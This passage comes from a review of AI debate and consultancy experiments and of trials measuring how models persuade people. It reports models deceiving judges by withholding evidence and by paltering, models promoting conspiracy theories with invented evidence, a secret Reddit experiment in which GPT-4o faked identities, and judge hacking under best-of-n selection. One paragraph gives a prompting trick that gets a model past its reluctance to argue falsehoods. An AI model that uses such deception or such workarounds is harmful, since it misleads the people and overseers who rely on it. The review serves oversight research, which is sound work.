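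| Correct side said something false and the judge found out | 4% | 8% |

The largest problem in consultancy was withheld evidence, which let a consultant deceive the judge without saying anything false. In "The Cool War", for example, the consultant left out the planted invoice. Careful questioning sometimes got the evidence out, but the judge had to guess what was missing. Khan and colleagues later found the same problem with models as consultants. When their human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that they had failed to get key quotations from a consultant arguing for it.

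Michael and colleagues expected this to get worse with larger bodies of evidence and more capable consultants. Only a few passages in a short story settle any given question, whereas a scientific literature may contain thousands of relevant papers. A consultant could give a judge a long list of real papers while leaving out the one that matters.

In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but only if they notice it. In 46% of the failed debates, the correct side had overlooked or misused something important. Some of the judges' mistakes would be easier to fix. A rule requiring a second round would have prevented the quarter of failures in which the judge stopped after one.

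More skilled debaters would presumably make fewer mistakes when arguing for the right answer, but they would also argue better for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked for wrong answers, or given up too easily. Some of the judges' 84% accuracy may therefore reflect weak arguments for wrong answers. This is hard to check from the transcripts, because a reader would have to invent a better argument for the wrong answer and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

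Judges usually decided firmly against a debater whom they caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers hadn't told them to punish lying. In at least one debate, even the debater with the correct answer lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

### Why early models gave themselves away

Researchers call a response self-defeating when a model admits or hints that the answer it is supposed to defend is wrong. For example, a model assigned a wrong answer to an algebra problem may solve the problem and state the correct answer. Such concessions inflate judge accuracy.

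The models might have lacked the skill to argue for falsehoods, or their training might have discouraged them from doing it. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might have been a weak consultant for wrong answers partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. They also said they might not have worked hard enough on its instructions. Khan and colleagues observed that models trained with RLHF tend to argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. They listed this "propensity for honesty" as a limitation of their study because it leaves open whether debate would work with models willing to deceive.

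How to interpret the early results depends on whether the models lacked skill or were reluctant to lie. If they lacked skill, their lies should improve as they become more capable, but if they were only reluctant, different training or instructions could change their behaviour immediately. Prompting can get around some of the reluctance. For example, a researcher can ask a model what mistake would lead to a particular wrong answer, then ask it to write the solution of a confident student who made that mistake. The model may produce the false argument this way even though it concedes when asked for it directly.

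### A quiz with an unreliable helper

Since 2024, several large trials have tested how well models persuade members of the public. The one most like a consultancy is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering general knowledge, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone. Others could chat with a helper, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

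For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the helper to steer the quiz taker toward the correct answer or the wrong one, so the helper knew when it was deceiving someone. Human helpers earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The quiz takers knew only that the helper might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

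| Quiz taker's helper | Accuracy when steered to the correct answer | Accuracy when steered to the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. The last column treats the trial as a consultancy and averages accuracy over the two assignments, as in the earlier studies. By this measure, human helpers made no difference and Claude lowered accuracy slightly. Claude helped more than people did when it steered quiz takers toward the truth, but it also misled them more. A second experiment, with the model DeepSeek v3 and a somewhat different set of questions, had a similar result. Quiz takers were right 75.3% of the time alone, 83.6% when the model steered them correctly and 57.8% when it steered them wrongly. The last two figures average 70.7%, almost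 five points lower than with no help.

In the hidden-story consultancies, the judge knew almost nothing without the consultant, so even an unreliable one could add information. The quiz takers already knew many of the answers, so listening could lower their accuracy more.

Claude's influence weakened during the quiz. On the first question, quiz takers followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a person's, and this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came from wrong answers, which quiz takers became less willing to accept, by about 1.6 points per question. They showed no clear decline in accepting correct answers, and they did not become warier of human helpers.

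Liu, Salvi and colleagues think that people learned to discount the model after seeing through one of its false arguments. Among people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, later compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% among the others. Some of this difference may be because some people are more sceptical than others. Still, the falling acceptance of wrong answers suggests that judges who deal repeatedly with the same unreliable adviser can get better at resisting it, at least on questions they know something about.

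### Conspiracy theories, argued both ways

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. They then had a text conversation with a model that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so promoting a theory almost always meant promoting a falsehood. In all but the third experiment, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

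The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all of its safeguards trained away. This model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. In the second experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not significant in either experiment. The ordinary model's safeguards had little effect, because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to, the same rate as the altered model.

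Arguing for the truth more often produced large changes in belief, an advantage the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion tended to persuade many people a little, while debunking persuaded fewer people but sometimes changed their minds almost completely.

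Participants didn't seem to notice that the promoting model was less reliable. They rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking model's, said it had given them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest it may have seemed less adversarial because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoting model affirmed their judgment while the debunking model challenged it.

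After the conversation, participants in the promotion group rated their belief again. The researchers then told them that the model might have used false information. A second conversation corrected the false claims one by one, and participants gave a third rating. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. In the second experiment, one participant's belief in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

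This second model did much of what an opponent does in a debate, since it had read the transcript and could point to specific falsehoods. It also had advantages that no debater gets, because it spoke last, the first model couldn't reply, and the researchers had already warned the participant about the first model.

### What happens when the model has to tell the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues also told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly a third of its effect in the first two experiments. The share of clearly false claims in promotion fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9%.

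The instruction to be accurate worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try. Often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, which lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, it did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction.

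The model still persuaded people toward falsehood to some extent, using largely true statements. In the second experiment, even the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A model can mention a suspicious fact and leave out the ordinary explanation, or place two true facts side by side so that they seem connected. The consultants also left out evidence. Checking each claim doesn't catch paltering, just as the quote tool in the debate experiments cannot reveal a passage that nobody has quoted.

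The fourth experiment compared four newer models, each with its developer's usual safeguards. As in the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The table covers only the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
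| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

When the first three argued against a theory, they lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points respectively. So Claude and Grok raised belief somewhat more than they lowered it, while Gemini lowered it more. Among the models that followed their instructions, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive.

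GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one, and refused in another 15.6%. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can build a capable model that favours accurate beliefs.

Using such a model in a consultancy experiment would bring back the problem of self-defeating responses. GPT-5.2 might be more willing to defend a wrong answer about a science fiction story than to defend a real conspiracy theory, so researchers would have to measure its compliance on their own task.

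Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The truth did have an advantage on this measure, since debunking greatly reduced people's willingness to share posts supporting the theory, while promotion had little effect on it. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe, but judges in the debate experiments report only what they believe.

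### More claims, true or not

Two large trials on political opinions help explain why models can be so persuasive for either side. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They checked 466,769 claims using a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate.

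Of the eight persuasion strategies tested, telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies such as moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

The additional facts were often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness also lowered accuracy slightly in some models.

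To test whether false claims were persuasive in themselves or just a by-product of making more claims, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. This didn't make it significantly more persuasive, but the test was rather weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the rest of the data, the researchers also found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive, once they accounted for the total number of claims.

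The second trial compared models with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, people and models argued for the same ten positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the positions, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and could earn up to £1,000 for the best performance.

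The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the models by about 13. Members of the public moved it by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written in their own past conversations. Their result rose to 9.7 points, which was still clearly below the models' result. The improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

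In 2023, Michael and colleagues found university debaters much better than GPT-4 at arguing a case. About three years later, models were beating world champions, but their advantage came largely from speed and length. The models wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to similar lengths and delays, the models persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

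Debate and consultancy experiments limit how much an arguer can write. Khan and colleagues allowed a consultant at most 900 words over three rounds, while the unrestricted models in the 2026 trial wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. These limits may remove part of what makes a current model persuasive. If so, the experiments understate how easily a model with no word limit could mislead a judge.

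The listeners were poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Parrish and colleagues saw a smaller version of this when their judges favoured answers with more quotations.

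When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) doubts that such results carry over outside the lab. Linch's best guess is that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and influencing crowds. Linch gives considerable weight to how little influence AI persuasion seems to have had outside the lab.

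Linch also discusses an experiment that supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The model did better than about 98% of the forum's users. It also invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. Linch considers the experiment unethical and unfair, but thinks these flaws make it a more realistic picture of how people might misuse persuasive AI.

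### How persuading the public differs from a consultancy

All of these trials resemble consultancy in having one arguer, an assigned side and no opponent. The audience's situation varies more.

| Trial | What the audience knew about the arguer | Where the audience started | Was there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (Michael and colleagues) | It was wrong half the time | Close to 50% for each answer | Yes, and the judge saw it after each session |
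| Quiz (Liu, Salvi and colleagues) | It might not be helpful | 70% correct without help | Yes, and the quiz taker earned money for choosing it |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | It was an AI, and its information might be inaccurate | Unsure, but with reasons on both sides | Usually, but corrections came only after the conversation |
| Policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | It could be a person or an AI | An existing political opinion | No |

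The most important difference is probably that consultancy judges are warned. They know that the recommendation is worthless as evidence and can test it. Someone talking to a chatbot about politics or a conspiracy theory gets no such warning, and may be sensible to trust the chatbot if it has usually been right about other things. We therefore can't infer from the public trials how often the same arguments would deceive a judge who knew that half of them were for the wrong side.

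Prior beliefs also affect how persuasive a false argument is. The stories are fiction that the judge has never read, so the judge has no opinion to defend and no knowledge to draw on, whereas people in the public trials had both. Existing knowledge can help a person spot a false argument, as it seems to have done in the quiz, but existing suspicions can also make a person more receptive to one, as the ratings of the conspiracy-promoting models suggest.

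A consultancy judge who learns the correct answer after each session can also learn which kinds of argument were misleading. The people in the policy trials got no such feedback, and most political opinions have no answer key. Those trials can measure whether individual claims were accurate, but not whether a persuader does better when arguing for the correct answer.

The outcome measures also differ. Consultancy studies average over correct and wrong assignments, so equal success in both directions leaves accuracy at 50%. Averaging the two groups in the first conspiracy experiment the same way nearly cancels out GPT-4o's effects, leaving a rise in belief of less than a point. That average applies when sides are assigned at random. A political campaign or a fraudster would argue one side to everyone, so the relevant figure would be the full 13.6 points.

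## Does more persuasive argument help the true answer or the false one?

Making models more persuasive helped the true answer when two of them debated stories that the judge could not read, but it helped the false answer when a single consultant argued about the same stories. It has made little difference in debates where the judge sees everything the arguers see. The experiments made models more persuasive without training them, mostly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge would find most convincing.

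### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides, and averaged the results. Suppose model X beats model Y in 80% of debates when X has the true answer and in 40% when X has the false one. X's win rate is 60%, so X is more persuasive than Y. The researchers don't need to know which answers are true to calculate the win rate, because each model defends each answer once.

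Not every pair of debaters can meet, so Khan and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should beat the second with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400</sup>)

A debater with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%. X's 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the researchers fixed one model, Claude 2.1, at zero and used a computer to find the other ratings that best reproduced the win rates.

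With an answer key, researchers could also rate each model separately for defending true answers and for defending false ones. The truth advantage is the first rating minus the second. When a model debates a copy of itself (self-play), the same formula predicts judge accuracy from the model's truth advantage. The predicted accuracy is 50% for no advantage, 64% for 100 points and 76% for 200. If a model becomes 100 points more persuasive on both sides, the judge is no more accurate. Greater persuasiveness helps the judge of a debate only if the correct side gains more from it than the wrong side does.

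Khan and colleagues recommend tuning debaters for Elo rather than judge accuracy, because conceding a false answer raises accuracy but lowers the debater's rating. But anything that sways the judge also raises Elo. In an early test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ratings rose when debaters wrote longer arguments, so the researchers kept almost all arguments in the main tournament between 70 and 150 words.

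### Twenty debaters

The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Most used best-of-*N* sampling, in which the debater writes *N* drafts of its argument and another model, the preference model, picks the one it rates most likely to win. Like the judge, the preference model could not see the story. Because the two debaters write at the same time, it scored each draft against a stock reply from the opponent. In one example, it gave two drafts of an argument about a suspicious narrator a 99.98% and a 95.4% chance of winning, and the debater used the first.

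Other versions used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic that could read the story suggested improvements and the debater rewrote its argument. This raised ratings less than best-of-*N* did, perhaps because writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument.

Each debater faced four others over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Sampling helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model, a great deal. With the best of 16 arguments, it beat its unassisted version 77% of the time, a lead of about 214 points. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving sooner, and its best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions were about equally persuasive.

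Models were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This trend also held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, although GPT-4-Turbo had chosen the arguments.

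Most of the spread in ratings came from differences between the four models. A better model may win more debates because it understands the story better, so the overall trend doesn't isolate the effect of selecting for persuasiveness. But accuracy still rose with persuasiveness among just the best-of-*N* versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

### How much the judges gained

For the main comparison of formats, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling did all the arguing.

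| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and that score. Michael and colleagues had found no advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, which suggests that debater quality mattered.

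The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 paid judges, who gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could question the arguers (*p* = 0.048). The chance to ask questions did not make them more accurate in debates. Their confidence helped indicate which verdicts were correct. In the debates they only read, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. The figure for direct answering is less comparable because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

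Khan and colleagues also tested whether weaker debaters would help people less. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling averaged a rating of 141 across the three model judges. The researchers replaced it with either a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 or a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60. Human judges were less accurate with either replacement than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite being 139 points apart, so ratings from model judges are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

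### Why did more persuasive consultants make judges worse?

In consultancy, the trend reversed, and judge accuracy fell as *N* increased. Consultants won more often, but the win rate rose more for those arguing for the wrong answer than for those arguing for the correct one. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had left the models worse at defending false answers, so selection had more room to improve those arguments and might also find deceptive approaches.

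That may be right, but the same pattern can appear when selection helps both sides equally. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a consultant's true answers and 50% of its false ones, for an accuracy of 65%. If the consultant becomes more persuasive by the equivalent of 200 Elo points on either side, the odds of acceptance are multiplied by about 3.2. The judge then accepts 93% of the true answers and 76% of the false ones, and accuracy falls to 58%. The consultant gains twice as many percentage points when arguing for false answers only because it had less room to improve when arguing for true ones. In a debate, 200 extra points on each side would cancel out.

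In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the judge in these consultancies accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. At that rate, accuracy cannot exceed 60%, because even a judge that accepts every true answer must also be accepting 80% of the false ones. A debate judge can't be gullible in this way, because accepting one answer means rejecting the other.

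Part of the contrast between the two formats comes from using a judge that trusted consultants too much, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a later paper from Michael's group, repeated the comparison with debaters the group had trained and a calibrated judge, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. According to Michael, debate was still the only format in which judge accuracy rose significantly with the arguer's skill.

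The RLHF explanation also cannot account on its own for the contrast between debate and consultancy, since the same models defended false answers in both formats. In debates, too, the preference model's scores varied more among the wrong side's arguments, so selecting arguments by score removed more weak ones from that side. The correct side's advantage still grew, which suggests that something else about debate favoured it.

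### Quotations and prose

Verified quotations are a likely reason why stronger debaters helped judges find the true answer. The stronger debaters quoted longer passages and had more of their quotations verified, while the weaker ones more often made up quotations. Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies in three versions: quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. In both formats, model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the false answer.

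An opponent can also quote the passages that a consultant would leave out, and the human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. The judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Greater skill would help those debaters find the decisive passage but would help those consultants avoid it.

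Kenton and colleagues consider this dependence on quotations a drawback, because a tool that certifies evidence for the judge may not exist for the questions people will most need help with. They also note that judges in the story debates became no more accurate after the first round or two. The opponent may have helped judges mainly through the evidence in its opening statement, and only a little by exposing flaws in the other side's case, which is central to the theory of debate.

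Part of the truth advantage may come from the models' reluctance to defend falsehoods. The tournament can't rule this out, because the models with the largest truth advantages were more capable but may also have had more thorough honesty training.

### Nine tasks instead of one

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the findings hold beyond science fiction stories. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, for all the arguing in their main comparison. They hid a text from the judge in three of the tasks and hid nothing in the other six, five of which used text and one images.

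Debate beat consultancy on every task. Judges also accepted fewer wrong answers in debate when the models chose their own sides. Debate did less well against direct answering. The table shows the results of that comparison on the eight text tasks.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
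| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges for the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Gemma was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. On the image task, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

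Khan and colleagues had the same difficulty before they chose the stories. They tested debate on ten other benchmarks with GPT-4 in every role, and it beat the best single-model method only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also failed to help a weaker judge, Claude 2, when the debaters and the judge could all see the whole question. Judges who haven't read the story have little besides the debate to rely on, so they are less able to ignore it than judges with their own view of the question.

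More persuasive debaters also made less difference in the nine-task study. The main debates used best-of-4 sampling, and when Kenton and colleagues used a single sample instead, judge accuracy did not fall substantially. They call this a mildly negative sign for training, since best-of-*N* is meant to approximate training. The test was fairly weak, because four samples is not many and the researchers asked the debater model which argument was most persuasive, whereas Khan and colleagues had used a preference model's probabilities.

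Kenton and colleagues based their Elo ratings for five debaters on opening statements alone, so no debater could reply to the other. All five had a truth advantage. On the hidden-text tasks, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with a debater's rating, as did judge accuracy. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and neither trend was clear. These ratings are not directly comparable with those of Khan and colleagues, because Kenton and colleagues' printed formula divides by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead means winning 61% of the time.

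The judge's reasoning errors may explain why better debaters added so little. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. In the story debates, the correct side usually lost because it failed to present the right evidence, which a more skilled debater could fix. More skill would help much less when the debater has already pointed out the flaw.

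### Making only one side more persuasive

In self-play, both sides improve together, so it is hard to tell whose skill helps the judge. The research group Arcadia Alignment separated the two sides' effects in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic has to argue that the solution is wrong, whether or not it is. In some versions the proposer then replies, and it may not concede either. A weaker model judges how likely the solution is to be correct. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both proposer and critic, and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge.

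Arcadia Alignment also measured a different outcome, how often the selected solution was correct rather than how often the judge was right. A judge that makes many mistakes can still steer selection toward correct solutions if its scores are informative on average.

For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. They could then calculate what best-of-*n* sampling would select for different values of *n*, without generating anything more. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*) by the judge's score, the chance of selecting the one with rank *r* is

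(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and the top ten together have an 89% chance. To optimise the critic as well, the researchers scored each solution by how well it would do against the most damaging of *m* critiques, so the proposer needs a solution that survives strong criticism.

Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval raised the share of correct solutions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, by about 20 percentage points as the number of sampled solutions (*n*) went from 1 to 20. On programming problems, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct solutions fell, so repeated sampling alone was enough to produce judge hacking.

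Adding an ordinary critic on the programming problems lowered the judge's approval and raised the share of correct solutions. A reply from the proposer raised the share of correct solutions further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. The gains on the first two tasks were larger than those from giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking, so extra length doesn't explain them.

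Optimising the critic made almost no further difference. A follow-up comment on the post suggests that many critiques help mainly because averaging their scores gives a steadier estimate of the solution's quality. Picking the most damaging critique added little more, except in programming debates that included a reply. An opponent may therefore be useful without being especially persuasive.

Arcadia Alignment doesn't regard the question as settled. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the method could not detect small effects. The critics also could not reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A stronger critic might matter more on harder problems, or against a proposer that had learned to get past an ordinary critic.

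*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found that most of debate's benefit came from the critic's first speech. The critic could agree with the proposer, so it had no assigned side. On logic puzzles with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the arguer and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Removing all the replies after the critic's first speech hardly changed the judge's performance.

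### When persuasion and truth move together

More persuasive argument should help the true answer when the best way to persuade the judge is to show evidence that is easier to find for the true side. In the stories, this evidence was usually a passage of text. In a programming problem, it can be a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong output. A critic attacking a correct program cannot find a real counterexample. Both sides can use length, confidence and fluent prose, so the effects of these at best cancel out in a debate, and in a consultancy they can lower the judge's accuracy.

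One of the problems used by Arcadia Alignment is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with *N* branches of length *M*. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the single example in the question. One critique tried two branches of length 1, calculated 6, and concluded that the formula happened to be right for that case. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A more persuasive critique calculated 4 for the same case and pointed out that the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

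Selecting for persuasiveness had worked, since the formula is wrong. But the correct answer for that case is 5, so the critique that convinced the judge contained an arithmetic error the judge didn't catch. A critic could presumably use the same kind of error to convince the judge that a correct program is wrong. A counterexample favours the true side only if the judge can check it.

The critic also has to be able to find a counterexample. On another programming problem, even the strongest critique of a faulty program contained no working counterexample. In its best attempt, the critic ended by admitting that the program handled the case correctly. On that problem, choosing the most persuasive critiques made the selected solutions less likely to be correct.

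## What changes when the model believes its side or chooses it?

When a model can choose its side, it usually chooses the correct answer. Judges then tend to accept the model's choice even when that choice is wrong, though an opponent makes those mistakes easier to catch. Models also seem more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, but the main experiment on this cannot fully separate the debaters' beliefs from the judge's.

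### True, believed and assigned

The correct answer, the answer a model believes and the answer it is assigned to defend can all differ. A model that has misread a story may sincerely defend the wrong answer, and would be arguing against its own view if assigned the correct one.

Kenton and colleagues asked their main arguer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, each question directly, without giving it a side to defend. It was correct on 88% of the questions based on a text hidden from the judge, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. If the model's direct answers count as its beliefs, then the half of consultants assigned the wrong answer were usually arguing against what they believed.

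| What the consultant defends | Text hidden | Nothing hidden | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, which it believes | 44% | 42% | 35.5% |
| Correct answer, which it doesn't believe | 6% | 8% | 14.5% |
| Wrong answer, which it doesn't believe | 44% | 42% | 35.5% |
| Wrong answer, which it believes | 6% | 8% | 14.5% |

On the hidden-text tasks, 88% of the consultants defending a wrong answer were arguing against their own view. Experiments with assigned sides therefore mostly measure how well a model defends an answer it would reject. They include few cases of a model sincerely believing a wrong answer, which is probably the more common problem with today's assistants.

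### Do models argue better for what they believe?

The theory of debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a lie is usually understood as something the speaker believes to be false. A debater that wrongly believes its side is right might argue as well as its opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before having them debate.

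The researchers used subjective questions, which have no official answer, so that they could study belief separately from truth. This means nobody can calculate how accurate the judges were. They started with 300 questions: 250 described a moral or causal scenario, and 50 were contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. The models' answers also followed stable priorities. For example, they consistently chose obeying the law over keeping a promise when the two conflicted.

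Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rather weak test of belief. It shows that a model reliably gives the same answer, which it might also do if it had learned in training that the answer was the acceptable thing to say.

Next, the researchers asked the models which side they wanted to defend, and described a judge who would probably disagree with them. In one case, the model had put duty above retribution, so the researchers described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but rarely switched when no judge was described. Claude and Gemini switched more often before consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often before debate.

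The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. Each debater spoke three times, for about 200 words a turn. As in Khan and colleagues' tournament, each pair of models argued both sides of every question.

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the answer they believed. Consultants also won more often with an answer they believed, whether they had chosen it or the researchers had assigned it. According to Carro and colleagues, the results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

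However, the judge's opinions could explain much of this. For a given question, the judge picked the same answer in 84.5% of its verdicts on simultaneous debates, whichever model defended it, and in 77.7% on consultancies. Carro and colleagues take this to mean that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs. Models from different companies often give the same answers to moral questions. If the debaters and the judge mostly agreed, the side a debater believed was usually the side the judge already favoured, and it would have won more often even if both sides had argued equally well. Having every model argue both sides does not remove this problem, because the judge still favours the same answer. Questions on which the debaters disagreed with the judge would be a better test.

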